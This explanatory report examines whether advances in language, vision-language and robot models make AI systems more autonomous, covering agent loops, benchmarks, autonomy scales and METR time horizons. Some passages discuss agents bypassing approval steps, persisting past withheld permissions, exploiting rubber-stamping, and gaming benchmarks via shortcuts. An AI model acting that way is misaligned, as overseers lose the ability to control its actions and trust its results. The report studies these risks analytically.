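# Is progress in language, vision and robot models making AI systems more autonomous and adaptable?

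## The systems in question and how they act

A language model is a computer program that produces text. A vision-language model also takes in images, and a robot model turns images and instructions into movement. Since about 2022, developers have been combining the three, so one model can now take a request and a camera image and output a command to a machine. The companies that build these models say the combined models are more autonomous and adaptable. Autonomy has several senses, which matter to different degrees for safety. In the most common sense, it means the ability to carry out a task without human help.

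The claim has three parts, concerning context-awareness, visual understanding and the robots themselves. Context-awareness means using relevant facts about the present situation, such as earlier text, the user's purpose and the setting. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, said the company's new general-purpose model fills routine gaps in a request from context, asks a question when the answer could change the outcome, and keeps to the original task when the user adds requirements midway. On visual understanding, Google's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* announced a model that can read gauges and reasons better about space across several camera views, and promised "a new level of autonomy" for machines that use it. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, wrote that most robots repeat a fixed program or follow a remote operator and cope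 badly with unpredictable surroundings, and presented Google DeepMind's models as the remedy. In November, Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, introduced a successor as more dexterous, reliable and safe in real-world settings.

These are sellers' descriptions of their own products. The claims also depend on each other, and that dependence needs checking. Google presents better vision as a source of autonomy, but a robot can locate a cup correctly and still drop it.

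### How a model handles text and images

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, give the general form, in which the probability of a whole text W is a product of such steps:

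p(W) = p(w₀) × p(w₁ | w₀) × p(w₂ | w₀, w₁) × …

Each factor is the probability of one piece of text, or token, given everything before it. The next token can therefore be influenced only by the text so far and the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training. Context-awareness in a language model is how well it uses the text so far.

Initial training adjusts the weights using very large collections of data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements since January 2025 have come less from size alone and increasingly from post-training, which is further training after this first stage, and from extra computing when a model is used. Much of that extra computing goes into reasoning, the working text a model generates before its answer.

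Before a model can process an image, software usually cuts it into small patches, and a network called an encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers in the same form the model uses internally for tokens. The model then processes the patches and words as one sequence and continues it with more tokens. It learns to relate images to text by training on pictures paired with text. Because the output depends on the whole sequence, a correct answer about a picture may depend more on the wording of the question than on the patches, so tests of vision need controls for this.

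### The loop that makes an agent

A model on its own only emits tokens. To act, it needs a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory, instructions and limits. An agent is a model with tools that can act, receive the result and act again, though the field has no settled definition of the word. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, quote OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and one from Anthropic that focuses on the model's control over its own process and tools. OpenAI's definition describes what a customer gets, while Anthropic's describes a mechanism, which is easier to inspect.

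*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how that mechanism works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Its example is a small request to add an architecture diagram to README.md, the file that introduces a software project.

The harness first builds a prompt, the full text sent to the model. The prompt contains general instructions and a list of tools, including a shell (a program that runs typed commands). It also covers the agent's permissions (which folders it may write to and when it must ask before running a command) and its surroundings, such as the current folder. The user's request comes last.

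The model's first output contains some reasoning and a tool call, but no diagram. The tool call is structured text that names the shell and a command for printing the file. The model cannot run the command itself, so the harness runs it, adds the call and the printed file to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back. The model can then use the file's contents to call for a command that writes the diagram, and perhaps another that checks the result. The cycle ends when the model produces an ordinary message instead of a tool call, in this case a report that it has added the diagram. In Bolin's example, the user replies that the diagram is missing the bike shed, and the loop starts again with the entire history still in the prompt.

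The agent's closing message is generated text like the rest of its output, so it proves nothing about the file, which a person or a further command has to check. The agent's memory of the job is whatever the harness keeps in the prompt, and its size is limited by the context window, the most tokens a model can handle in one call. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can reach that limit. Codex then compacts the history, replacing it with a shorter list of items that stands in for it. Compaction can lose details, such as why an earlier fix failed, so OpenAI added an experimental feature with GPT-6 Astra that keeps running notes and leaves the older history searchable.

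People set how much the agent may do without asking. They do this in the harness, and can tighten or loosen the permissions without changing the model. Codex's sandbox limits what commands can reach, but it covers only Codex's own shell tool, so tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own restrictions.

### From choosing steps to moving the gripper

Robotic systems use the same loop with different tools, and the main change in the field since 2022 has been to give the model finer commands to issue.

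SayCan, which Google researchers released in April 2022, used a language model purely to choose steps. The robot, an arm on a wheeled base in a kitchen, had a repertoire of short skills such as "find a sponge" or "go to the table". Ahn and colleagues had noticed that a language model asked for help with a spilled drink might suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is no use if the kitchen has none or the robot cannot work one. Their answer was to stop the model from writing freely and have it score the available skills. For each skill the system multiplied two numbers:

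- p(ℓ | i), the language model's probability that the skill's description ℓ is a sensible next step for the instruction i;
- p(c | s, ℓ), the probability that the robot would complete the skill from its current state s.

The second number came from a value function, a separate network that predicted whether an attempt would succeed. It had learned this by trial and error, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Suppose the instruction is "bring me an apple" and no apple is in view. In this example, with made-up numbers, the language model gives "pick up the apple" 0.6 and "find an apple" 0.2, while the value function gives them 0.05 and 0.9. Multiplying the two numbers gives 0.03 for picking up the apple and 0.18 for finding one, so the robot looks for an apple. The system then added that step to the prompt and scored the options again, repeating this until the highest-scoring step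 was "done".

Separately trained software controlled all of the arm's movements. In *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) recounts that the language model's broad knowledge helped determine what the arm did but not how it moved, and that generating the movements was the greater limitation for many real tasks.

Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *RT-2*, removed that division by training existing vision-language models to output movements in the same format as words. They described each movement with eight whole numbers: one to signal the end of the task, three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for how far it opens. For all but the first, they divided the possible range into 256 equal steps and assigned each step to a token, so a robot command became a short string that the model could learn to produce like any other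 text. The training data combined web images and text with demonstrations collected on 13 robots over 17 months in an office kitchen. During robot tasks, the model could choose only tokens that stood for valid movements.

The researchers called this a vision-language-action model, or VLA. It could use its web knowledge to guide its movements, for example by placing an object on a particular number or icon that the robot data had never included. Its physical skills stayed within the range of the demonstrations. When a developer calls a robot adaptable, it can be unclear whether the robot can learn new motions or only recognize new objects.

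By late 2026, general-purpose models built for text, code and computer work were giving robots movement commands without going through a VLA. The best-known case is GPT-6 Astra. In the basic set-up in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), the harness sends the model camera images and the robot's current state, the model returns a target position for the gripper, and the robot moves there before the harness sends new images. This is the same as the README loop, except that the model controls an arm instead of a shell. Phillip Isola of MIT calls such systems robot-use agents and likens the model to a puppeteer. In *Robot-Use Agents* (2026), he argues that any robot with an internet connection could become a tool for them if a software update gave the model access to the robot's sensors and motors. Hackers might exploit the same access.

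Even under "direct" control, other software has to convert a gripper target into joint movements, and a walking robot needs a fast controller to keep it upright while the model computes. Astra pauses for seconds at a time between movements to compute, Williams notes, which rules out most tasks where the surroundings keep changing.

The older arrangements are still in use alongside the newest. Gemini Robotics 2.5 is a vision-language-action model (VLA). *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents its companion model as a tool for understanding video and orchestrating tasks, a role closer to that of the language model in SayCan. So "an AI model controls the robot" can mean that the model picks the next task or that it sets every position of the hand, and evidence about one is of little use in judging the other.

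### What a benchmark score measures

Most of the evidence for progress comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with rules for attempting them and a scoring method, often the share of tasks completed. Fixed tasks make it possible to compare systems, but the scores depend on the harness around the model and the rules chosen for the test as well as on the model itself.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, shows how much the harness, the software that connects a model to its task, can affect results. Systems score higher the fewer actions they need compared with people. The official harness was deliberately simple so that models from different companies would be tested under the same conditions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes an earlier model's low score partly to this simple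 design. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each turn, eventually without a record of its earliest moves. When OpenAI's engineers kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, which condenses older history, the same model's score tripled.

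OpenAI has an obvious interest in the more favorable settings, but its explanation is sound because its products use them too. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, says the two harnesses measure different things. The plain one compares models on equal terms, and the other measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. The foundation now reports both scores. Launch announcements need more careful reading. OpenAI's results table for GPT-6 Astra compares a score from the company's own harness with a figure for the previous model that matches its score under the official one, so the gap reflects both a better model and a better harness.

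The rules of a test also affect the results, especially in robotics. A step limit ends an attempt after a set number of actions. With a higher limit, a robot that drops a block has time to pick it up again. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* allowed up to ten times the official number of steps in most of its simulated tests, and let the model prepare notes and code from recorded demonstrations beforehand. Its tests on real robots provided no demonstrations, normally had a 60-minute time limit, and relied on a person to judge the outcome. In tests of direct control, *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, paused the simulation while the model computed its next command. That is a fair way to test whether a model can choose the right movement, but it doesn't show whether the model can do so in time.

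A higher success rate is therefore evidence of a better model only if the harness and the rules have stayed the same. Even then, the agent may have used a shortcut to get the score instead of doing the task as intended. Lassiter and Bent report that evaluations seldom catch this.

Evidence from outside benchmarks also has limits. Logs of everyday use show which tasks people give to agents, but people choose tasks they expect to go well. Incident reports show that a failure can happen but rarely how often, because nobody reports runs in which nothing went wrong.

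| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Timed tasks | How long a job, in human working time, can an agent finish alone? |
| Controlled tests of context and vision | Does the output change when the relevant fact or image changes? |
| Simulation | Can a model choose workable movements when mistakes cost nothing? |
| Real-robot trials | Do those movements succeed with real objects, contact and delay? |
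| Adaptation experiments | How does performance hold up, or recover, under conditions the system was not prepared for? |
| Usage logs and field trials | How much do people let agents do, and when do they step in? |
| Service records | How often do working robots and driverless cars need human help? |
| Safety evaluations | Does a system overstep its limits when a test gives it the chance? |
| Incident reports | Has a system overstepped its limits, or caused harm, outside a planned test? |

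## What autonomy and adaptability mean, and which kinds matter for safety

A company that calls its agent more autonomous may mean that the agent can finish more work alone, or only that customers can let it work with fewer checks. Critics of autonomous AI often mean a system that pursues aims nobody gave it. Evidence that a system is autonomous in one of these senses doesn't show that it is autonomous in the others, so each sense needs its own name.

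Unaided capability is what a system can do without human help, whether or not anyone lets it. Granted autonomy is how far the people in charge let a system act without approval or supervision. Self-directed action is when a system pursues aims that no user or developer set or approved, or exceeds its limits without their approval.

The distinction between ability and permission predates language models. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) separated self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to take care of itself, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. NASA's engineers micromanaged its early Mars rovers, which could have done more by themselves, because failure would have cost so much. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance, and they call the opposite mistake, giving a machine more freedom than its competence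 justifies, over-trust. Despite its name, their "self-directedness" matches granted autonomy, because it concerns what people permit. Self-directed action is closer to a definition they attribute to Michael Luck and colleagues, who treated generating one's own goals as the mark of autonomy.

### Four hard cases

Ability, permission and self-direction come apart even in quite ordinary machines.

| System | Unaided capability | Granted autonomy | Self-directed action |
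|---|---|---|---|
| Home thermostat | One narrow task, usually done well | Full, within that task | None |
| Simple trading program with full authority over an account | Very low | Very high | None |
| Coding agent that can work for days but must ask before each step | High | Very low | None, unless it acts without asking |
| Driverless car with remote helpers | High on suitable roads, with some human help | High on those roads | None in choosing a route |

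Bradshaw and colleagues give the example of a thermostat, which needs no supervision because its task is so small, but would fail as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. Saying that a system can work unaided therefore means little without specifying the task and setting.

Suppose the trading program sells everything whenever a price falls by 5%. One faulty price feed could ruin its owner overnight, although the program can't plan and has no aims. All of the danger comes from its authority over the account. The coding agent can plan, but it needs approval to run commands. Its owner could remove the approval step in a minute, which would greatly increase the agent's granted autonomy but not its capability. If the agent instead found a way to run a command without asking, that would be self-directed action, even if the command were harmless and useful.

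Some of a driverless car's competence may come from people in a control room, and only service records can show how much. When the car chooses a lane, it is not taking self-directed action, because the passenger set the destination and the company approved this way of getting there.

Other cases are less clear. An agent that deletes old backups after a request to free up disk space may have misread a folder name, had no way of knowing that the backups mattered, or acted against an instruction to leave them alone. Only the last is clearly self-directed action, and an investigator needs the agent's full prompt and history to tell which happened.

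### What the scales grade

Several scales for AI agents draw on the levels of driving automation defined by SAE International, an engineering body. There are six levels, from 0, where a human does all the driving, to 5, where the vehicle drives itself in all conditions. At Level 2 the car combines automated functions, but the driver must stay engaged. At Level 3 the car does all the driving in certain conditions, with a driver ready to take over. At Level 4 the car needs no driver, but only in specific conditions. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) says the levels depend on how restricted the environment is, who is responsible for the driving and who takes over when something goes wrong. They do not measure how well the car drives, so a Level 4 car could in principle crash more often than a Level 2 car with an attentive driver.

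*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a system's work into four functions: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, so the model grades them separately instead of giving the whole machine one grade. The coding agent in the table gathers and analyzes information by itself, proposes a step, and waits for a person before carrying it out.

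Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade the role left to the user. They take one agent with one set of tools, give it one request (to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022), and describe how it would behave at each of five levels:

1. The user is an operator, who plans and does the research while the agent suggests search terms and summarizes on request.
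2. The user is a collaborator, who edits the agent's plan, splits the work with it and can take over its part at any time.
3. The user is a consultant. The agent leads and asks for preferences, and the user can request changes but may be unable to take control.
4. The user is an approver, whom the agent interrupts only when it needs a password, can't get past an obstacle or wants a signature for a consequential action.
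5. The user is an observer, with activity logs to read and an emergency off switch.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapted the driving levels into a general scale from A.0, no autonomy, to A.5, full autonomy. They also grade three other properties: efficacy (how much a system can change its environment, and how much that environment matters), the complexity of its goals, and its generality. These grades can distinguish systems with the same level of autonomy. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, and the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both get A.3, but AlphaGo's efficacy is only E.1, because it can affect only a game, while Claude's is E.3. A Waymo driverless car gets A.4 and E.4. The autonomy scale mixes ability with permission, because A.3 describes what a system can do independently, while A.4 adds a condition about the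 oversight that people keep.

Cihon and colleagues tried to grade autonomy by reading an agent's code without running it. They worked with AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, and scored five features as low, middle or high: the actions available, the environment, how agents pass work to each other, when a human can give input, and how much a user can see. Some of these are easy to find in the code. For example, a single AutoGen setting determines whether an agent seeks human input after every step, only when deciding whether to stop, or never.

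Three researchers inspected the code of ten applications and scored their autonomy. Eight could run arbitrary code, and seven never consulted the user after starting. The researchers' agreement was 0.64 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It fell to 0.30 for the actions available to the applications, partly because developers' custom tools complicate the review. Code inspection takes few resources and carries no risk of an accident during the test. It captures the autonomy that developers build in, but misses how users behave and what the model does in situations the code does not cover.

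### One agent, two grades

The coding agent that must ask before each step belongs near the bottom of Feng and colleagues' scale. At level 1, an agent may propose actions but can't carry them out until the user approves. The coding agent doesn't fit this level exactly, because it makes its own plans, while a level 1 agent leaves long-term planning to the user.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses a different scale, based on how much the model controls what a program does. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successive levels above that, the model chooses between paths, picks tools, and decides whether to continue. At the top level, it writes and runs new code, and the paper calls such a system a fully autonomous agent. The coding agent fits that description. The paper also gives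 a narrower definition, which requires the code to go "beyond predefined constraints". Under that definition, an approval step that the agent can't bypass would take it out of the top level. The two scales give different results because Feng and colleagues grade the user's part in the work, while Mitchell and colleagues grade the model's control over the program.

A low grade can also mean that an agent lacks an ability that would make it safer. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) rated its agents only level 2 on the researcher Mirsky's scale from 0 to 5, even though they could send email, run shell commands and manage files. Level 3 requires an agent to recognize when a situation exceeds its competence and hand control to a human, which these agents could not reliably do.

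None of these autonomy scales measures self-directed action. The closest is the top grade for goal complexity in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme, which is for a system that can generate its own goals without bound. But that grade describes an ability and doesn't measure whether a system stays within the limits people set.

The EU AI Act also combines ability and permission. In the wording that Cihon and colleagues quote, it treats systems as autonomous to varying degrees if they have "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and "capabilities to operate without human intervention". The first phrase best fits granted autonomy and the second best fits unaided capability, so the coding agent scores low on the first and high on the second.

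### Whether levels are worth having

Bradshaw and colleagues think defining levels of autonomy is misleading. They cite a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense. The task force urged the department to stop debating definitions of levels because a mission consists of many functions, some running at once, and people and machines can divide each one differently from moment to moment. Bradshaw and colleagues add that levels can't always be ranked, since a machine can be low on self-sufficiency and high on self-directedness at the same time, as the trading program is.

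Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have argued over the same point. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, question whether levels predict human performance well enough to guide the design of complex systems. Wickens, one of the originators of the four-function model, replied to a similar critique by David Kaber. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), he argued that simplifying parts of the model and elaborating others could meet some of Kaber's concerns.

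For AI agents, the practical answer to the objection about mixing dimensions is to grade each dimension separately. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) use one five-step scale for what an agent can do and another for what the company allows it to do. They place advanced coding agents at the fourth step for capability, but a coding agent whose actions need approval would be no higher than the third step for permission. They keep the number of steps small because lawyers and risk managers have to apply them too. A single permission grade can still hide the difference between an agent that may read every file and one that may delete them.

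### Does autonomy rise with capability?

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision. A developer can build the same model into an agent that asks about everything or nothing, so more capability need not bring more autonomy. Others define autonomy as an ability. *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy* bases it on how well a system achieves goals under uncertainty, and Lassiter and Bent describe a scale by Morris and colleagues on which higher levels of autonomy arrive as AI capabilities progress. The dispute is therefore partly about definitions, since autonomy defined as an ability must grow when that ability does.

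Feng and colleagues don't fully separate the two either. They propose to measure autonomy by running an agent without help and then adding human involvement, round by round, until it reaches a set success rate. This measure would give the same grade to an agent that needs a lot of involvement because it can't do the task and one that needs just as much because its developer built it to stop and ask.

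Zheng and colleagues take a middle position, in which a system's capability sets the upper limit on what it should be permitted to do. This is sensible advice for a manager, but nothing enforces it. The owner of the trading program, for example, has given it a great deal of authority even though it has almost no ability.

Developers can design an AI system so that it gets no more permission as it becomes more capable, but whether people keep permission fixed is an empirical question. There are pressures to loosen it. An approval step takes time, and a person who has approved 200 good suggestions may stop reading the next one. Feng and colleagues describe this rubber-stamping as an open problem and ask how an agent whose aims conflict with its user's might exploit it. They also point out that an agent that can earn money after one simple approval is about as risky as one that needs no approval.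 A formal autonomy level therefore sets only an upper limit on how closely people supervise the agent. Measuring how much autonomy users grant in practice requires usage logs.

### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should build fully autonomous agents, because once people hand over a decision, they can no longer check it before it takes effect. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems. At the levels below full autonomy on their scale, developers still determine what code an agent can reach and can, for instance, block it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes and runs its own code can create security breaches no developer foresaw, and might override human control. Individually safe steps can also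 combine into a harmful result.

They consider the opposing view that full autonomy would help scientists understand intelligence, correct human irrationality, or come with an artificial general intelligence that could help with problems such as climate change and hunger. They answer that people should keep some control over such a system too. Feng and colleagues are more permissive and think a level 5 agent may be justified in a closed environment, or where users would make the result worse because the material is too complex for them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reject full autonomy unless the system's effects are fully contained, its capabilities are limited and it is robustly aligned, meaning that it dependably acts as people intend.

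The case is strongest as a warning about agents that nobody can stop. It is weaker evidence about how risk grows, because Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research, news and product marketing and sorted the possible benefits and harms by the values at stake, but did not measure how often harm occurs at each level of autonomy. Their top level also covers more than it may seem to. Coding agents such as Codex now routinely write and run code, so whether one counts as fully autonomous depends on whether its sandbox and approval rules actually constrain it.

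### Adaptability, robustness and wide training

Adaptability is how well a system keeps working, or learns to work, when the task or surroundings differ from those it was prepared for. Mitchell and colleagues define it similarly, as the extent to which a system can update its actions in response to new information or a changed context.

Robustness is easier to test. Lassiter and Bent define it as success under perturbations, which are disturbances to the conditions of a task, and give a formula for changes in the environment:

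R = min(A₁ / A₀, 1)

A₀ is the share of tasks an agent completes normally, and A₁ is the share it completes after the change. An agent that drops from 80% to 60% gets a robustness score of 0.75. One that completes 20% both times scores 1, so the score means little without the success rate. In one of the paper's examples, an agent reads out graduates' names from a table after someone has swapped the first-name and surname columns, but the correct announcement stays the same.

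Adaptability matters most when the old behavior no longer works. In another example from Lassiter and Bent, an agent has to remove security tags from clothes, but its tool has moved to a different work station. Repeating the usual movements will fail, however steadily the agent performs them. The agent has to notice the failure, look for the tool and change its plan.

Broad training can look like adaptability. A robot that has practiced on thousands of cups will probably manage the cups in an unfamiliar kitchen. This is as useful to its owner as adaptability would be, but the new cups may not differ in any important way from those in training, so success with them is weak evidence that the robot could handle a jammed drawer. A test of adaptability needs some record of what the training covered and a change that falls outside it. Showing that the system learns also requires later attempts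 to go better than the first.

### From more capable to more dangerous

The argument that more capable systems bring more dangerous autonomy has several steps, and each needs evidence of its own.

1. Systems can complete longer, more varied or more consequential tasks without help. The evidence for this is timed tasks, controlled tests and real-robot trials that keep the harness and the rules the same from one model to the next.
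2. People respond by granting more autonomy, with fewer approvals, wider access or less supervision. Usage logs and field trials can test this if they follow comparable tasks over time.
3. More harmful actions then get through. This needs error rates, the volume of use and the share of errors that people catch.
4. Some systems act toward aims, or past limits, that nobody approved, and greater capability does not remove the tendency. The evidence would be safety evaluations that state the limits clearly and check for evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is probably being tested), together with incidents outside tests.
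5. People and monitoring software fail to notice or stop such actions in time. Trials of monitoring and shutdown against capable agents would test this.

Ordinary accidents require only that people use AI systems more, permit them to do more and catch too few of their mistakes. A loss of control also requires that a system act without approval and that people fail to stop it. The trading program shows that a system with very little capability can cause an accident, so better models are neither necessary nor sufficient for danger.

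Better models may also make fewer mistakes, which is the most serious objection to the argument as it applies to accidents. A small calculation shows what the answer depends on. If an agent takes N actions, a share p of them is harmful and people catch a share c of those, the number that get through is

N × p × (1 − c)

In a hypothetical example, an older agent takes 1,000 actions a month, of which 2% are harmful. People catch 90% of the harmful actions and miss 2. A newer agent is harmful only 0.5% of the time, so its users trust it with 10,000 actions a month and catch only 60% of the harmful ones, missing 20. The newer agent acts harmfully a quarter as often but causes ten times as many uncaught harms, because people use it more and check it less. With the old volume and level of attention, it would have caused one uncaught harm every two months.

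The count leaves out severity, which depends heavily on whether anyone can undo the action. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who authorizes it. Zheng and colleagues contrast a coding agent's change to a software repository, which a person can roll back, with a command to an industrial chemical process, which a person can't. Requiring approval for the chemical command makes a mistake less likely but no easier to repair.

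Unapproved action is less directly related to capability. A better model may follow instructions more closely, including instructions about limits, but it may also be better at getting around obstacles, which is part of adaptability. When something blocks its work, Feng and colleagues' level 5 agent tries one solution after another or changes its approach to avoid the problem. That is useful when the obstacle is a missing file. If the obstacle is a permission the agent's owner deliberately withheld, the same persistence becomes self-directed action. A test that counts only finished tasks would record both cases as successes.

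## Timed tasks: how long a job an agent can finish alone

The best-known measure of what a model can do unaided is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Hours of human work are easier to picture than a percentage score on an ordinary benchmark, which means little to anyone who hasn't seen the tasks. The time horizon also puts very weak and very strong models on the same scale, whereas a benchmark score stops rising once models solve nearly all the tasks. By this measure, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-2 could manage tasks that take a programmer about two seconds, and GPT-5 could manage tasks of around three hours.

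### How METR computes a horizon

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. A short task may be to look up a fact. A longer one, which takes programmers about eight hours, is to improve trade execution software by writing custom CUDA kernels (small programs that run on graphics chips) without removing any existing features. A task has to be one connected piece of work. A thousand one-hour math problems count as a thousand one-hour tasks, because many people could divide them up.

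METR first times people on the tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, who generally get the same instructions and tools as the models and work as fast as they can. METR discards failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow attempt. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that there are typically about four attempts per task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time and used an expert's estimate instead.

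Next, METR tries out harnesses on a small practice set and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set, up to a limit on tokens and time. Software and human reviewers check the runs for cheating, and METR corrects the scores where necessary.

The last step is to fit a curve to the successes and failures. METR's original formula is

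ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task, and t is the human time for that task. The number α reflects how capable the model is, and β how fast its success falls each time the task length doubles. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success, which is zero when p is 50%. The fitting procedure chooses the α and β that best match the results, with less weight on tasks from large families of similar ones. Solving for t then gives the two horizons METR publishes:

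h₅₀ = 2^(α/β)

h₈₀ = 2^((α − ln 4)/β)

The ln 4, about 1.386, appears because the odds of success at 80% are 4 to 1.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope β of 1. With t in hours, α = log₂ 16 = 4. For the 80% horizon, log₂ t = 4 − 1.386 = 2.614, so t is about 6 hours. On the same curve, the model's chance of success is 98% on a one-hour task, 73% on an eight-hour task and 27% on a 32-hour task.

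These figures depend heavily on the slope. In the 2025 paper, 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.6. With that slope, the 80% horizon in the example would be 3.2 hours. At 99% success, the horizon would be about 40 minutes with a slope of 1 and about 5 minutes with a slope of 0.6. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

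The logistic curve is also a convenient choice. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies the same method to a collection of mathematical problems, and cautions that the curve does not describe how a model's reasoning breaks down as problems get harder. The time horizons estimated this way depend on the mix of tasks and the human completion times used.

### Results up to November 2026

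In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated 14 models. Five of the estimates show the range:

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
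| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |

Progress is fast even at the edges of these intervals. The original paper found that the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. For models released since 2023, the doubling time is 131 days on the enlarged suite, compared with 165 days on the old one. For models released since 2024, it is 89 days on the enlarged suite.

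Part of that speed-up comes from the change of tasks. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though neither model had changed. METR attributes most of the shifts to the new tasks and to chance, and only a small share to its new testing software. The two suites share 155 tasks, according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), so the second does not independently confirm the first.

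The suite was already running short of hard tasks. It had 31 that would take a person eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, testers need plenty of tasks on which it fails. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a member of METR's staff, reports that the suite had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and that in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on May 8, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current suite. An estimate in that range shows that the suite is nearly too easy for the model, but gives little idea of how much longer a task the model could finish.

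On November 20, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing figures from The Information, that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, that length grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original rate of doubling every seven months.

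Faisal adds that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. The one-week figure could therefore be far off, but the conclusion that horizons have grown from minutes to days is much less uncertain. Even if every long task really took half the estimated time, GPT-6 Astra's horizon would still be about 20 hours, more than 300 times that of the first GPT-4.

### How far to trust the figures

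METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans could be too high or too low. METR thinks they probably overstate how long an expert would need, because the people it hires lack the background that someone doing similar work every day would have. But METR also says the way it pays them pushes the times toward a lower bound. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists the pay as $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses worth $25 to $150 an hour, including one for finishing faster than everyone else who tries the task.

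*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, since a task that some experts fail is harder than the successful times suggest. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, so a 16-hour horizon could be anything from 7 to 37 hours.

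The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is because if every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor as well, which leaves the doubling time unchanged. Only an error that differs between short and long tasks can change the trend. ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which the public data can't confirm or rule out. In that case, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

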